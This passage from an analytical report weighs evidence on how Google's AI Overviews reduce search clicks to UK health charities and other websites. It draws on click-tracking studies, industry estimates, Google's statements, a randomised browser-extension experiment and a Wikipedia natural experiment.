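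Tank's figures do not fully fit this explanation. Healthcare was among its five least affected sectors, according to Hospitality Today's *Hospitality takes the hardest hit from Google’s AI search shift*. Tank's healthcare sites may have belonged mainly to clinics and dentists, which people look up to book appointments, but this is a guess.

Some of the gap may come from comparing estimated traffic with measured traffic. A tool that estimates visits from search rankings will miss the effect of an AI Overview if its calculations still use the old click rate. Measured data for businesses does look worse than Tank's estimates. Digiday (2026) reported that organic traffic fell by an average of more than 10% in Google Analytics data for 54 clients of the marketing group Brainlabs, 24 of them British, while traffic across Tank's 16 sectors grew by an average of 3.7%. But the Brainlabs data runs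 to April 2026, months after Tank published, and Downs and Cohen found a large fall using estimates, so the use of estimates can't alone explain why traffic to Tank's charities grew.

Timing is another reason not to treat Tank's result as evidence against the Press Gazette charities' claims. Tank published in October 2025, so it missed most of the twelve months that McPhee's charities described, as did PIF and Torchbox. The panels that extend into 2026 cover British cultural organisations and American non-profits. Health charities may have lost more readers after the autumn of 2025, or their losses may have levelled off as they did at the museums and theatres, but none of these studies tracked them long enough to show which.

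All the panels also come from agencies with something to sell. Mackereth and Foong end their article by offering two paid audits, and One Further invites cultural organisations to get in touch. Blue State's *New era of search AI and fundraising* presents the 35% fall alongside advice on becoming an "AI-ready" organisation and an invitation to talk. This commercial interest is more likely to affect how the agencies explain a fall than how they count it, though an agency whose clients have steady traffic has less reason to publish a study. The traffic growth Tank found at some charities and The Brick Factory's nearly flat total for non-profits are harder to discount on these grounds, because a large loss would have done more to promote the agencies' services.

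## What click tracking shows, and Google's reply

A charity can see from its traffic totals that it has lost readers, but not what those readers did on Google's results page. Researchers who track clicks study this directly by comparing how often people click on a link in searches that produce an AI Overview and in searches that don't. The main comparisons all show fewer clicks when there is an Overview, but they are limited because the two groups of searches were different to begin with.

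### What 900 Americans clicked on

The best-known figures are in Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew studied 900 US adults who had installed an app that recorded the web addresses they visited. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 18% produced an AI summary. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary about 1% of the time. They ended their browsing session after 26% of the pages with a summary and 16% of those without one.

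The 1% figure may be slightly low because Pew collected only the first three links from each summary. Even if it were 2% or 3%, the extra clicks would not make up for those missing from the ordinary search results.

The comparison can make summaries appear to reduce clicks even when they have no effect. Suppose 600 people search Google for a charity's name to find its website, and half click on a link. Another 400 ask a question about a disease, and a tenth click, whether or not they see a summary. If Google shows a summary for 200 of the questions and for none of the name searches, the click rate is 10% on pages with a summary (20 of 200) and 40% on pages without one (320 of 800).

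Pew's searches did differ in roughly this way. Only 8% of one- or two-word searches produced a summary, compared with 53% of searches of ten words or more and 60% of those that began with a question word. Many short searches come from people who already know which site they want. But the bias can also run in the other direction. Someone who looks up a football score usually gets it from one of Google's older answer boxes and clicks on nothing, and that search counts as having no AI summary.

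Google dismissed the study for its "flawed methodology and skewed queryset" in a statement printed in Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged*. Google did not explain the flaws, as Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* pointed out. If Google meant that searches with summaries are a different kind of search, its objection had some merit.

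The other objections in the Search Engine Journal article are weaker. Duane Forrester, formerly of Microsoft's search engine Bing, thought the sample was too small because people make almost 500 billion Google searches a month. But a sample's precision depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population. If the searches were independent, the margin of error on Pew's 8% would be about half a percentage point. The real margin is wider, since one person's habits affect many searches, but it would have to be many times wider to explain a gap of seven points.

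The article also criticised Pew for repeating the March searches in April to see which produced a summary. Google's results change, so Pew must have put some searches in the wrong group. But such random mistakes make two groups look more alike, so the true gap was probably larger than Pew reported.

### Estimates from the search industry

A better method is to compare click-through rates from before and after AI Overviews were introduced. Law did this in *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* for Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. Ahrefs took 150,000 informational search terms that had an Overview in December 2025 and 150,000 that did not. For both groups, it looked up the top result's click-through rate on desktop computers in December 2023 and December 2025.

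| Search terms | December 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No Overview in 2025 | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| Overview in 2025 | 7.3% | 1.6% |

The two groups had almost the same click-through rate in 2023, so Ahrefs had removed much of the difference that complicates Pew's comparison. Clicks per impression then roughly halved even on the terms without an Overview. If the terms with an Overview had lost the same share, their rate would have dropped to 3.7%. It dropped to 1.6%, which is 58% below that, the figure in Law's title. Ahrefs had estimated the effect at 34.5% in April 2025. The new estimate is smaller for results further down the page, falling to 19.4% for the tenth.

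The 58% figure is often quoted without the total fall in click-through rate. On terms with an Overview, the rate dropped by 5.7 percentage points in two years, but it would have dropped by about 3.5 points anyway if it had fallen at the same rate as on other terms. A charity that saw this drop on its leukaemia page and attributed all of it to AI Overviews would overstate their effect more than twofold.

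Law suggests the wider fall was caused by other Google features that answer questions on the results page. Part of that fall may not be real, because the logging error in Search Console was still inflating impressions in December 2025, which lowers the click-through rate. If the error affected both groups equally, it does not affect the 58% figure.

SISTRIX, another company that sells search data, found a similar percentage drop by a rougher method. *AI Overviews in Germany*, its analysis of over 100 million search terms, reports that 27% of searchers click on the first result on an average page, but only 11% do when there is an Overview, a drop of almost 60%. SISTRIX compared Overview pages with the average for all pages, not with the same searches before Overviews arrived. That average includes searches for named websites, which raise the 27%.

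The agreement with Ahrefs is also weaker than it looks. Ahrefs found that 1.6% of searchers click on the first result beneath an Overview, while SISTRIX found that 11% do in Germany. A difference between countries is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap, so the two companies must be counting different things. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Cut Germany’s Top Organic CTR By 59%* similarly notes that SISTRIX's and Pew's results might differ because of the countries or the methods.

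SISTRIX also converted the loss per search into a loss per website, which is more useful. Overviews appeared for only about 20% of German search terms, and SISTRIX estimated that they reduced organic clicks to websites by 6.6% overall. Losses varied widely between sites. The weather site wetter.com lost 0.18%, recipe sites about 1% and parenting sites over 24%. Specialist health sites lost the most, at around 30%. Among them, herzstiftung.de, the website of the German Heart Foundation, a patient charity, lost 29.7%.

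That is the closest any of these companies came to a figure for a charity like Blood Cancer UK. It is an estimate of the clicks the site lost to Overviews, not a recorded fall in its traffic. If people searching about heart disease have always clicked less than the average searcher, the true loss is smaller.

Both companies' data stops too early to show whether the losses are still growing. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) provides some evidence that they have levelled off. Seer, a marketing agency, tracked search terms for 53 brands from January 2025 to February 2026. On terms with an Overview, the organic click-through rate fell from 3.2% to 1.3% by December, then rose to 2.4% by February. Seer had predicted a further decline and warned readers not to forecast a recovery from such a short period. Losses among the cultural organisations that Downs and Cohen tracked also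 stopped growing in early 2026, which makes a levelling off a little more credible.

Seer's figures for 2025 need some care because Seer labelled each term by whether it had an Overview at the latest check, then applied that label to every earlier month. Some of the "Overview" terms therefore had no Overview in January 2025, and the fall during the year reflects both new Overviews and changes in how people used pages that already had one.

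Meanwhile, the click-through rate on terms without an Overview rose from 2.8% to 3.8%. Seer's best guess was a "selection effect", in which Overviews appear on the searches of people who only want an answer, and the remaining searches come from people readier to click. This would widen the gap between the two groups without any further harm from Overviews. But if each term kept the same label throughout, no term could have left the group without Overviews, so the rise would have to come from a change in the people searching or in something else on the page.

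Extra citations also increased the impressions in Seer's data, as they probably had at Torchbox's health charities. Between September and October 2025, impressions for brands that Overviews cited rose from 15.8 million to 33.1 million while their clicks stayed at about 400,000, so the click-through rate halved. Clicks fell by a quarter the following month, but a brand watching only the rate could easily have missed this among the larger changes in the rate.

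Cited brands still did better than uncited ones. On informational searches, Seer counted about 33,500 clicks per million impressions where there was no Overview, 20,700 where an Overview cited the brand and 9,400 where it did not. A citation may bring clicks, or Google may tend to cite the pages that rank highest and would get more clicks anyway.

### Is health the most exposed topic or one of the safest?

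A charity's losses depend on how often Overviews appear, as well as on the clicks lost each time one does. In *Health coverage is getting killed by Google AI Overviews*, Tobitt (2026) reported SISTRIX's estimates for the sections of major UK news websites. An Overview appeared 72% of the time when health articles were competing for a place in Google's results, the highest rate of any section. Technology was second at 47%, and football was last at 5%.

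Only three newspapers had a health section that SISTRIX could separate from the rest of the site. Coverage was 87% for The Sun, 70% for The Independent and 59% for the Daily Mail, an average of 72%. Three newspapers are weak evidence for a claim about health in general, but Torchbox found coverage of around 70% for NHS condition terms using a different set of searches, which makes the claim more plausible.

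Tobitt also quoted the fall from 27% to 11% in first-result clicks, without mentioning that it came from Germany. To estimate the loss to a whole site, a better number in SISTRIX's German data is the share of searches that lead to a click on any organic result. That share is 57% for an average search and 33%, or 42% lower, for a search with an Overview. If the same pattern holds for UK health searches, a health site would lose about 30% of its clicks from search when Overviews appear on 72% of them. This is close to the estimate for the German Heart Foundation but doesn't independently confirm it, because both use SISTRIX's click rates.

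Two months after Tobitt's article, the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a UK trade body, released a study in which health looked like one of the safest topics. Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, reported that Google search visits to the publishers' health and wellness content had risen by 7%, while their total visits from Google had fallen by 7.1%.

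| | SISTRIX, in Tobitt | AOP, in Reeves |
|---|---|---|
| What it measured | How often an Overview appeared | Change in sessions from Google search |
| Period | 14 January to 24 April 2026 | April to June 2025, against January to March 2025 |
| Websites | Health sections of three newspapers | Health content among 147 domains from eight publishers |
| Result for health | 72% | Up 7% |

Both results can be true because one concerns exposure and the other visits. If a third more people had searched for health topics in the second quarter, and the share who clicked had fallen by a fifth, sessions would still have risen by about 7%.

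The dates matter even more. The AOP's study, published in July 2026, compared year-old traffic from two consecutive quarters. British users had been seeing Overviews since August 2024, and Torchbox's health charities were already getting fewer clicks per impression before the first of those quarters began. Any readers that health publishers had already lost were missing from both quarters, so the AOP could not have detected the loss.

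Comparing neighbouring quarters also mixes in seasonal changes. Travel visits rose by 22% and sport by 37%, and some of the travel increase surely came from people planning summer holidays. The season explains the health figure less well, since many people look up diets and exercise in January. Perhaps the publishers had some popular health stories that spring.

The AOP's breakdown by type of content is more relevant to charities than its breakdown by topic. Visits to guides and how-to articles fell by more than 20%, while visits to health and wellness analysis rose by 46%. A page explaining what myeloma is is much closer to a guide than to a columnist's analysis of a health story. Reeves gives no figure for health guides alone. Healthline, a commercial site made up largely of such guides, lost 48% of its UK audience in the year to March 2026, according to the Ipsos figures Tobitt quoted.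 Those figures count its whole audience, not just visitors from Google.

The AOP also says that an Overview makes people 18% less likely to click through, a much smaller effect than Pew or Ahrefs found. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) attributes this figure to an Ipsos study of UK users, and it seems to reflect what people said they would do. Reeves reports in *AOP CRUNCH* that 34% of respondents say they would click on at least one link shown with an Overview, compared with 41% for a normal Google search. Pew's panel clicked on a link in fewer than one in ten visits to pages with a summary. People seem to overestimate how often they click, so the survey is a poor guide to the size of the loss.

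### Google's case

Google's fullest answer to these studies is *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025). Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in August 2025 that total organic clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year. She attributed this to people searching more and asking longer questions, and to Overviews putting more links on the page. She argued that someone who wants the date of the next full moon may not click, but someone who wants to explore a subject or buy something still will.

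Reid also claimed that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks" than a year earlier, which she defined as clicks after which the user doesn't quickly go back to Google. In a later interview, reported in Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, she said that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, in which a person opens a page, picks up one fact and leaves. In her post, she attributed the findings of outside research to flawed methods, isolated examples and falls in traffic that began before the AI features did.

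The last criticism is fair for some of the evidence about charities. Click-through rates halved more widely in Ahrefs' own data, so someone could easily blame Overviews for losses that had other causes.

Reid's claim about the total is compatible with heavy traffic losses at health charities, and she came close to admitting this. She wrote that people's changing habits were sending less traffic to some sites and more to others, including those with forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand accounts. A charity's patient forum might therefore gain visitors, though its page defining MGUS probably would not. Search experts quoted in *Google told to ‘stop the BS’* (Tobitt, 2025) argued that any stability was mainly helping the biggest sites.

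How much Google traffic has fallen depends on which websites are counted. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that page views from Google Search fell by 34% between December 2024 and December 2025 across the publishers that use Chartbeat, an analytics company. Chatbots supplied less than 1% of these publishers' page views, so they had not replaced the missing readers. Pixel Envy calculated that Google's organic results supplied 44.1% of traffic to US government websites in the first part of 2025, down slightly from 46.4% in 2024. Reid was describing the whole web, which neither group represents.

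Reid's measure of quality also suits some websites better than others. Someone who opens a charity's page, copies down the helpline number and goes straight back to Google has made a poor click by her definition, though the charity may consider the visit very valuable. According to PPC Land, a randomised experiment found no improvement in the remaining clicks, even by measures like Reid's.

In July 2026 Nick Fox, the Google executive in charge of search and related products, gave a rough figure, writing that Google's AI search features alone were sending websites "billions of clicks" a week. Search Engine Journal's *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* quotes the post. Fox also repeated that Search as a whole sends billions of clicks a day.

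We can tell very little from those two statements about the share of clicks that come from AI features. If "billions" means anywhere from two to nine billion in each case, the share could be as low as 3% or as high as 64%. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) noted that Fox did not say websites were getting more clicks than before. Google did say this in an older post about zero-click searches, where it claimed to have sent more traffic to the open web every year since its creation. "Relatively stable" and "billions" are more cautious claims, but the change in wording does not prove that the total has fallen.

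Fox's number is much higher than Pew's 1% would imply. If people make almost 500 billion searches a month, see summaries on 18% of them and click on a summary's link 1% of the time, they would make only about 200 million of these clicks a week. Fox claimed at least ten times as many. Google has expanded its AI features since Pew's study, AI Mode now adds more clicks, and people may have become more willing to follow the links. Google may also be counting clicks that Pew did not. Whatever the reason, it would be unwise to assume that only 1% of people who see an Overview in late 2026 click on its links.

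### The data Google has not published

Reid's post contains no click totals, no breakdown by type of website and no definition of "quickly". Fox gave no baseline and no method. Google could settle much of the argument by publishing clicks for health searches with and without an Overview, before and after the launch, but has not.

The Search Console report on AI features still had no click data in late August, but a charity can use it to see which of its pages appeared, in which countries, on which devices and on which dates. Google said it might add other measures over time.

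The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has ordered Google to supply the missing click data. The order is part of the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which sets rules for how Google uses websites' content in its AI features. It covers content from anyone who publishes on the web, including charities. According to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must give publishers their impressions, clicks and click-through rates in AI features, along with data for judging the quality of the visits. The deadline was 3 December 2026.

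The rule allows Google to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode into one figure, so a charity may not learn which of them sent it a reader. A count of clicks also leaves out people who would have opened the leukaemia page if there had been no summary above it. Estimating their number requires hiding the summary from some searchers and seeing what they do.

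## What experiments show about cause and size

In early 2026, Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, who work at the Indian School of Business and Carnegie Mellon University respectively, ran a test of this kind, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). They hid AI Overviews from one group of Americans and left them in place for another. They assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups should have been alike in everything else, and a clear gap in clicks must come from the Overviews. Studies that only observe people's searches can't rule out other causes in this way. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same click rates as Pew, explicitly warns that its data cannot support causal claims.

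### How the experiment worked

Agarwal and Sen recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 3,710 who started the screening survey, 1,065 ended up in the study, according to PPC Land. All of them lived in the United States, searched mainly with Google and used Chrome as their only desktop browser. They also needed a normal browsing history, including visits to at least 25 websites in the previous 20 days, which kept out people who used their computers mostly for paid surveys. Agarwal and Sen removed 19 others whose job was rating search results for Google.

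Each participant installed a Chrome extension, a small program that can record or change what the browser shows. For 396 people, it only recorded their searches and clicks. For 374, it also removed any Overview as the page loaded and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. For the remaining 295, it redirected every search to AI Mode. Each person took part for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February. More than 95% of people in the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so hardly anyone can have changed their behaviour because they guessed the study's purpose.

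The table gives the results from the April draft, which covers about 70,000 searches by the first two groups.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that trigger an Overview** | | |
| Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches that don't** | | |
| Organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

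Because of the Overview, websites lost 0.23 of the 0.61 clicks they would otherwise have had, or 38%. The bottom half of the table is a check on the method. It covers searches where the extension had no Overview to hide, and there the two groups behaved almost identically.

Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June, and it now reports 0.37 clicks with an Overview and 0.62 without. The abstract of Agarwal (2026), *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, reports a 39.8% loss of clicks and a 34.5% increase in zero-click searches. The researchers also swapped the groups after the first two weeks. People who began to see Overviews clicked less and people who stopped seeing them clicked more, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*. Only about 60% of participants kept the extension after being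 paid, so the swap is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it is unlikely that something other than the Overviews produced both results.

Agarwal and Sen counted clicks to outside websites from anywhere on the page, so the 39.8% figure already accounts for the links inside Overviews. In August, they wrote that those links supplied about 8% of all clicks. That is three or more clicks for every 100 searches with an Overview, compared with about one in Pew's data, but far fewer than the 25 lost.

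The experiment also gives some support to Pew's simpler method. Among people who saw Google as usual, clicks were 40% lower on searches with an Overview than on searches without one. The causal effect reported in the same draft was a 38% reduction, so the simple comparison was nearly right in this sample. Because the participants clicked much more often than Pew's panel, the percentage loss is safer to apply elsewhere than the number of clicks.

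### A loss of 39.8% is not a gain of 39.8%

Organic clicks rose from 0.38 to 0.61 when the researchers removed Overviews, an increase of about 60%. On the June figures, the increase is about two-thirds. *Google’s bounce clicks defence just collapsed under a test*, an article by a search consultant, gives the increase as 38%, but that is the difference as a share of the larger number, 0.61.

Suppose that, without Overviews, a charity's myeloma page would get 1,000 clicks a month from the searches that now trigger them. The average effect, a 39.8% fall, would leave it with 602. If the Overviews were then removed, clicks would have to rise by 66% to get back to 1,000, because a 39.8% rise would bring them only to 842.

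### Which searches lose the clicks

Nearly all of the loss in clicks came from Overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. On those searches, people clicked an average of 0.32 times per search with the Overview and 0.60 times without it. When the Overview was lower down, they clicked 0.68 times with it and 0.69 without.

Moving every Overview down the page might solve the problem, but these data can't show whether it would, because Google, not the researchers, chose the positions. Google may put Overviews lower on searches where people already intend to visit a website, and the high click rate on those searches suggests that it does. Testing the effect of position would require moving the same Overview up and down the page at random.

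The June revision also sorts searches by purpose. Informational searches, in which someone wants to learn something, made up 71% of the sample, and 53% of them triggered an Overview. Hiding the Overview added 0.26 clicks per informational search. Overviews appeared for 15% of navigational searches, in which someone is looking for a particular site, and 6% of transactional ones, such as looking for something to buy. Hiding them had no measurable effect on clicks for either type, though there were too few of these searches to rule out a modest effect. This fits what The Brain Tumour Charity described, since a donor who types in a charity's name is making a navigational search, while someone who asks about a symptom is making an informational one.

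Age may matter too. Hiding the Overview added about 0.32 clicks per search among people older than 37 and 0.18 among the rest. Most cancers are more common later in life, so a cancer charity's readers could be more likely than average to stop at the summary. There is some reason for caution, because Agarwal and Sen made five such comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely, and the older group includes people in their late thirties.

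### Were the lost clicks worth having?

Reid defended Google by saying that Overviews mostly remove visits in which people leave almost at once. The June revision tests this with three measures of what people did after they clicked. In both groups, people returned to the results page after about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab, and roughly 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without any further action. Time spent on the site did not differ measurably either.

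The visits that websites lost to Overviews were probably about as good as the ones they kept. For every 100 searches that trigger an Overview, people make 37 clicks when it is shown and 62 when it is hidden. About seven of the 37 are visits of under ten seconds, or 18%, and the share stayed at about 18% when the Overviews were hidden. If Google were right, many of the 25 extra clicks would have been poor visits, and the share would have risen. If 20 of them had been that short, for example, it would have reached 43%.

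This is the best evidence so far against the "bounce click" argument, but it does not directly contradict everything Reid claimed. She compared all of Google's clicks with those of a year earlier, and her average could have improved for reasons unrelated to Overviews. In Seufert's podcast *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen allowed that Google might be measuring something else. He and Agarwal could not see whether visitors bought anything, and they had too few clicks from inside Overviews to judge separately. The extension also did not track calls or donations, the equivalent outcomes for a charity.

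Surprisingly, people also did not miss the Overviews. After two weeks, both groups rated their overall satisfaction with Google at about 4 out of 5, and their ratings for information quality and ease of finding it were just as close. A summary of the research from Agarwal's institution, *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen), concludes that Overviews reduced traffic "without improving the search experience".

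That claim is a little stronger than the survey supports. Agarwal told Seufert that an Overview might make a search slightly more convenient without the person remembering it two weeks later. The survey could detect a large difference, because people sent to AI Mode rated their satisfaction with Google about 1.1 points lower. But they were forced to use AI Mode for every search, even when they only wanted to find a familiar website, which is much more annoying than losing a summary. Satisfaction ratings also don't measure whether people came away with correct information, which matters more to someone with a new diagnosis than whether the search felt easy.

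### Did Overviews make people search more?

Websites could lose clicks on each search without losing traffic overall if Overviews encouraged people to search more often, which is part of Google's explanation for its stable totals. Agarwal and Sen found no sign of this. People who saw Overviews averaged 98 searches in two weeks, five more than people who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

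However, the estimate is too imprecise to settle whether Overviews increase searching. Its margin of error runs from about 22 fewer searches to 12 more, so Overviews could have increased searching by a fifth without the experiment detecting it. Two weeks is also a short time for people to change what they use Google for. The total number of clicks is more informative. Each person whose Overviews were hidden made about 7.6 more clicks on the affected searches than the normal 16, and roughly the same number as before on all other searches. Across all searches, Overviews reduced websites' organic clicks by about 15%. That is much less than 39.8% because most searches did not trigger an Overview.

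The AI Mode group made even fewer outside clicks, at 0.36 per search compared with 0.53 for people using Google normally, a drop of about a third. Agarwal and Sen treat this as only a rough indication, because many participants uninstalled the extension or found ways round it, and those who stayed may have been unusual. Their counting method may also have understated the drop. They treated a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, so clicks from several questions could count towards a single search.

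Agarwal and Sen (2026) registered their plans for *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick the best-looking result afterwards. They hoped for about 1,500 participants and got 1,065. The shortfall hardly matters for the main result, because they had calculated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks. It matters more for the comparisons by age or type of search.

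### What happened to Wikipedia

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) examines what happened to Wikipedia when Google launched Overviews. An experiment with paid volunteers can't show this kind of effect on a real website. Wikipedia publishes how many visitors each article gets from search engines, and it is a useful comparison for a health charity's website because both exist mainly to explain things.

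Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used a natural experiment, in which events rather than researchers expose some people to a change and not others. Google gave Overviews to all US users in May 2024 but did not show them by default in the European Union until early 2025, after the study period. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. The researchers could therefore compare the same article in two languages, such as the English and German pages on leukaemia, before and after the US launch.

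Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unexposed group from the change in the exposed group. It assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The table shows average monthly visits from search for the nearly 500,000 articles in the English–German comparison.

| Edition | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
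| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

Search visits to articles in the English edition fell 15.7%, but visits to German articles fell 10.8% without any Overviews, perhaps because people look up less in summer. If visits to English articles had fallen by the same percentage as German ones, the average would have been about 3,764. It was 3,559, so the estimated effect of Overviews is a 5.45% loss. The comparison with French gives 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month.

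#### Why the estimate fell from 15%

These figures come from the version of the study dated August 2026. An earlier version reported a fall of about 15%, and the difference is large enough to need explaining.

The earlier version used different data, counting daily page views from all sources, not just search, and comparing English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. More importantly, it compared the number of views lost, not the percentage. English articles had about ten times as many views as the others. If every language had lost a tenth of its views over the summer, English would have lost far more views, and the comparison would have wrongly attributed most of that loss to Overviews.

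The choice of method makes a large difference in the newer data. English articles lost 663 monthly visits and German ones lost 67. The difference is 596 visits, or about 14% of the English starting figure, which is close to the old result. Comparing percentages in the same data gives a fall of 5.45%. One check in the earlier version had already used percentages and found a fall of only 3.5%. The lower figures, which come from comparing percentages, are the ones to use.

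The method still assumes that English and German traffic would have moved together without the launch, and five months of earlier data is not much to judge that by. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no steady drift between the two languages in those months, and a mock launch date in March produced no false effect. However, the gap between the languages did vary from month to month. Their test shows that the result for German holds as long as the two editions drifted apart each month by no more than 40% of the largest monthly change before the launch, which they consider robust. This is reassuring if the monthly differences cancel out, but less so if something else, such as faster take-up of ChatGPT in the United States, pushed the editions apart in the same direction every month.

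#### Why it is so much lower than the experiment's

The two percentages measure different things. Agarwal and Sen's 39.8% is the loss on searches where an Overview appeared, while Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's 5% is the loss across all search visits to English Wikipedia, most of which Overviews could not have affected.

If 40% of those visits came from the United States and 90% of them came through Google, only 36% could have been affected in the first months. A 5% fall in the total would then require a fall of about 14% in American visits from Google. If each Overview cuts visits by 39.8%, Overviews would have to appear on about 35% of the searches concerned. Pew found them on 18% of all searches in March 2025, but on 60% of those that began with a question word, so 35% seems reasonable for an encyclopaedia. Readers in Britain and some other countries began to see Overviews before the end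 of 2024, which would lower the required figure slightly.

The 5% is therefore no reason to think the experiment's estimate is too high, though the two studies may still disagree, since nobody knows the real coverage for searches that led to Wikipedia. Google's Overviews also cite Wikipedia often, which could soften its losses, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that other publishers may have lost more. Some sites may have gained. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite work by Zhang and colleagues, which found that comments on the discussion site Reddit increased after Overviews arrived.

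### How much of a charity's loss can Overviews explain?

The experiment compares searches with and without an Overview, while the charities in the Press Gazette article compared one year with the next. British users already had Overviews in the first year, so the effect of Overviews on the charities' comparison depends on how much more often they appeared in the second.

A short calculation shows how large it could be. Let e be the share of clicks that an Overview removes when it appears, and c the coverage, meaning the share of a charity's searches that trigger one. For every 100 clicks that the charity would get with no Overviews at all, it gets 100 × (1 − e × c). If coverage rises from c₀ in the first year to c₁ in the second, search traffic falls by

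1 − (1 − e × c₁) ÷ (1 − e × c₀)

If e is 0.398 and coverage doubles from 40% in the first year to 80% in the second, the charity's clicks fall by 19%, from 84 of every 100 possible clicks to 68.

That is a substantial loss, but smaller than several of those the charities reported. To produce the 27% fall at The Brain Tumour Charity, coverage would have to rise from 40% to about 97%. No increase could produce the 53% fall on Blood Cancer UK's leukaemia page, because even going from no Overviews to an Overview on every search would cause a fall of only 39.8%. The estimated loss also depends heavily on the starting coverage.

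| Coverage in the first year | Largest possible fall, if coverage reaches 100% | Coverage needed for a 27% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 68% |
| 20% | 35% | 82% |
| 40% | 28% | 97% |
| 70% | 17% | Impossible |

The bottom row may be the most realistic for health, because Torchbox and SISTRIX found coverage of around 70%. If coverage for a charity's disease pages was already that high in the summer of 2025, it had little room to grow, and an increase from 70% to 72% would have reduced traffic by only about 1%. A charity that compared two full years, August to August, would have had lower average coverage in the first year, because Overviews were still spreading.

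The Brain Tumour Charity's 27% loss is in visits to its whole website. Its visits from search probably fell by more, so the loss is harder to explain than it appears in the table.

#### What could make up the difference

The most obvious possibility is that an Overview takes more than 39.8% of the clicks from a page that answers a simple factual question. That figure is an average across all kinds of search, and the loss was already 47% when the Overview was at the top of the page. If coverage doubled from 40% to 80%, an Overview would have to take 53% of clicks to cause a 27% fall, which is less than the 58% that Ahrefs estimated for the top result. To cause a 53% fall, it would have to take 87%, which seems too high for a typical search, though perhaps not for one like "is MGUS cancer".

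The earlier Wikipedia study provides some evidence against this explanation. Science and technology articles, the group closest to medicine, lost the smallest share of their views, and culture articles lost the largest. This evidence is weak, because those percentages have the same problem as the 15%.

Overviews may also have become more effective at keeping people on Google, which could happen if the summaries got better or longer. If coverage stayed at 70% and the reduction in clicks grew from 34.5% to 58%, as Ahrefs' estimates for the top result did during 2025, traffic would fall by 22%. Ahrefs' two estimates may not be strictly comparable, but a growing effect would explain how charities could keep losing readers after most health searches already had a summary.

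AI Mode and chatbots would add to the loss. The effects multiply, so the total can be large even if no single effect is very large. Suppose coverage doubles from 40% to 80%, a fifth of the people who used ordinary search switch to AI Mode, and one in 20 asks ChatGPT instead of Google. The first change reduces search traffic by 19%. The second reduces it by only another 3% or 4%, because ordinary searches were already producing fewer clicks, and the third reduces it by 5%. Together they reduce search traffic by about 26%. The shares of people switching are invented, since no one has published them for British health searches.

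Rankings could matter more than any of these for a single page. When an Overview was at the top, people in the experiment clicked the first ordinary result 0.12 times per search and the second only 0.04 times. A page that slipped from first to second could lose about two-thirds of its clicks, more than it would lose to the Overview itself. The loss would probably be somewhat smaller, because some of that gap exists only because Google is good at putting the page people want first. Still, a small slip could turn a 20% fall into a 50% one, and Blood Cancer UK did not report its rankings.

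Google often changes its rankings, which can make the effect of Overviews hard to isolate. It released a core update, a broad revision of its ranking system, in August 2024, the same month that Overviews reached the UK. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) treats both the update and Overviews as possible causes of the fall in news sites' search traffic. The study also found that direct visits to those sites, by people who type in the address or use a bookmark, had been declining since before Overviews existed. If charities have lost direct visitors too, figures for their total website traffic will include losses unrelated to search.

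#### How far to trust the calculation

The formula assumes that searches that trigger an Overview would otherwise produce as many clicks as those that don't. The experiment supports this, since the two kinds of search produced 0.61 and 0.66 clicks each once the Overviews were removed. The formula also assumes that people make the same number of searches each year, that the charity's pages keep their rankings and that the charity loses the same share of clicks as the average website. The last assumption is the weakest, because a charity that an Overview cites prominently may lose less than 39.8%, and one whose information appears without a visible link may lose more.

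The 0.398 figure may not apply to Britain. Agarwal and Sen studied Americans on desktop computers, and many people look up symptoms on their phones. An Overview takes up more of a phone's screen and pushes the first ordinary link further down, which could make the loss larger. But phone users may also scroll past the Overview out of habit. Neither study measured these effects on phones.

The number also covers only January and February 2026. Google changed the model behind Overviews during the experiment and has since redesigned the results page. Sen told Seufert that the effect could shrink as people learn to skip the summaries, or grow if Google moves searches towards something like AI Mode.

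## How accurate the AI answers are on health

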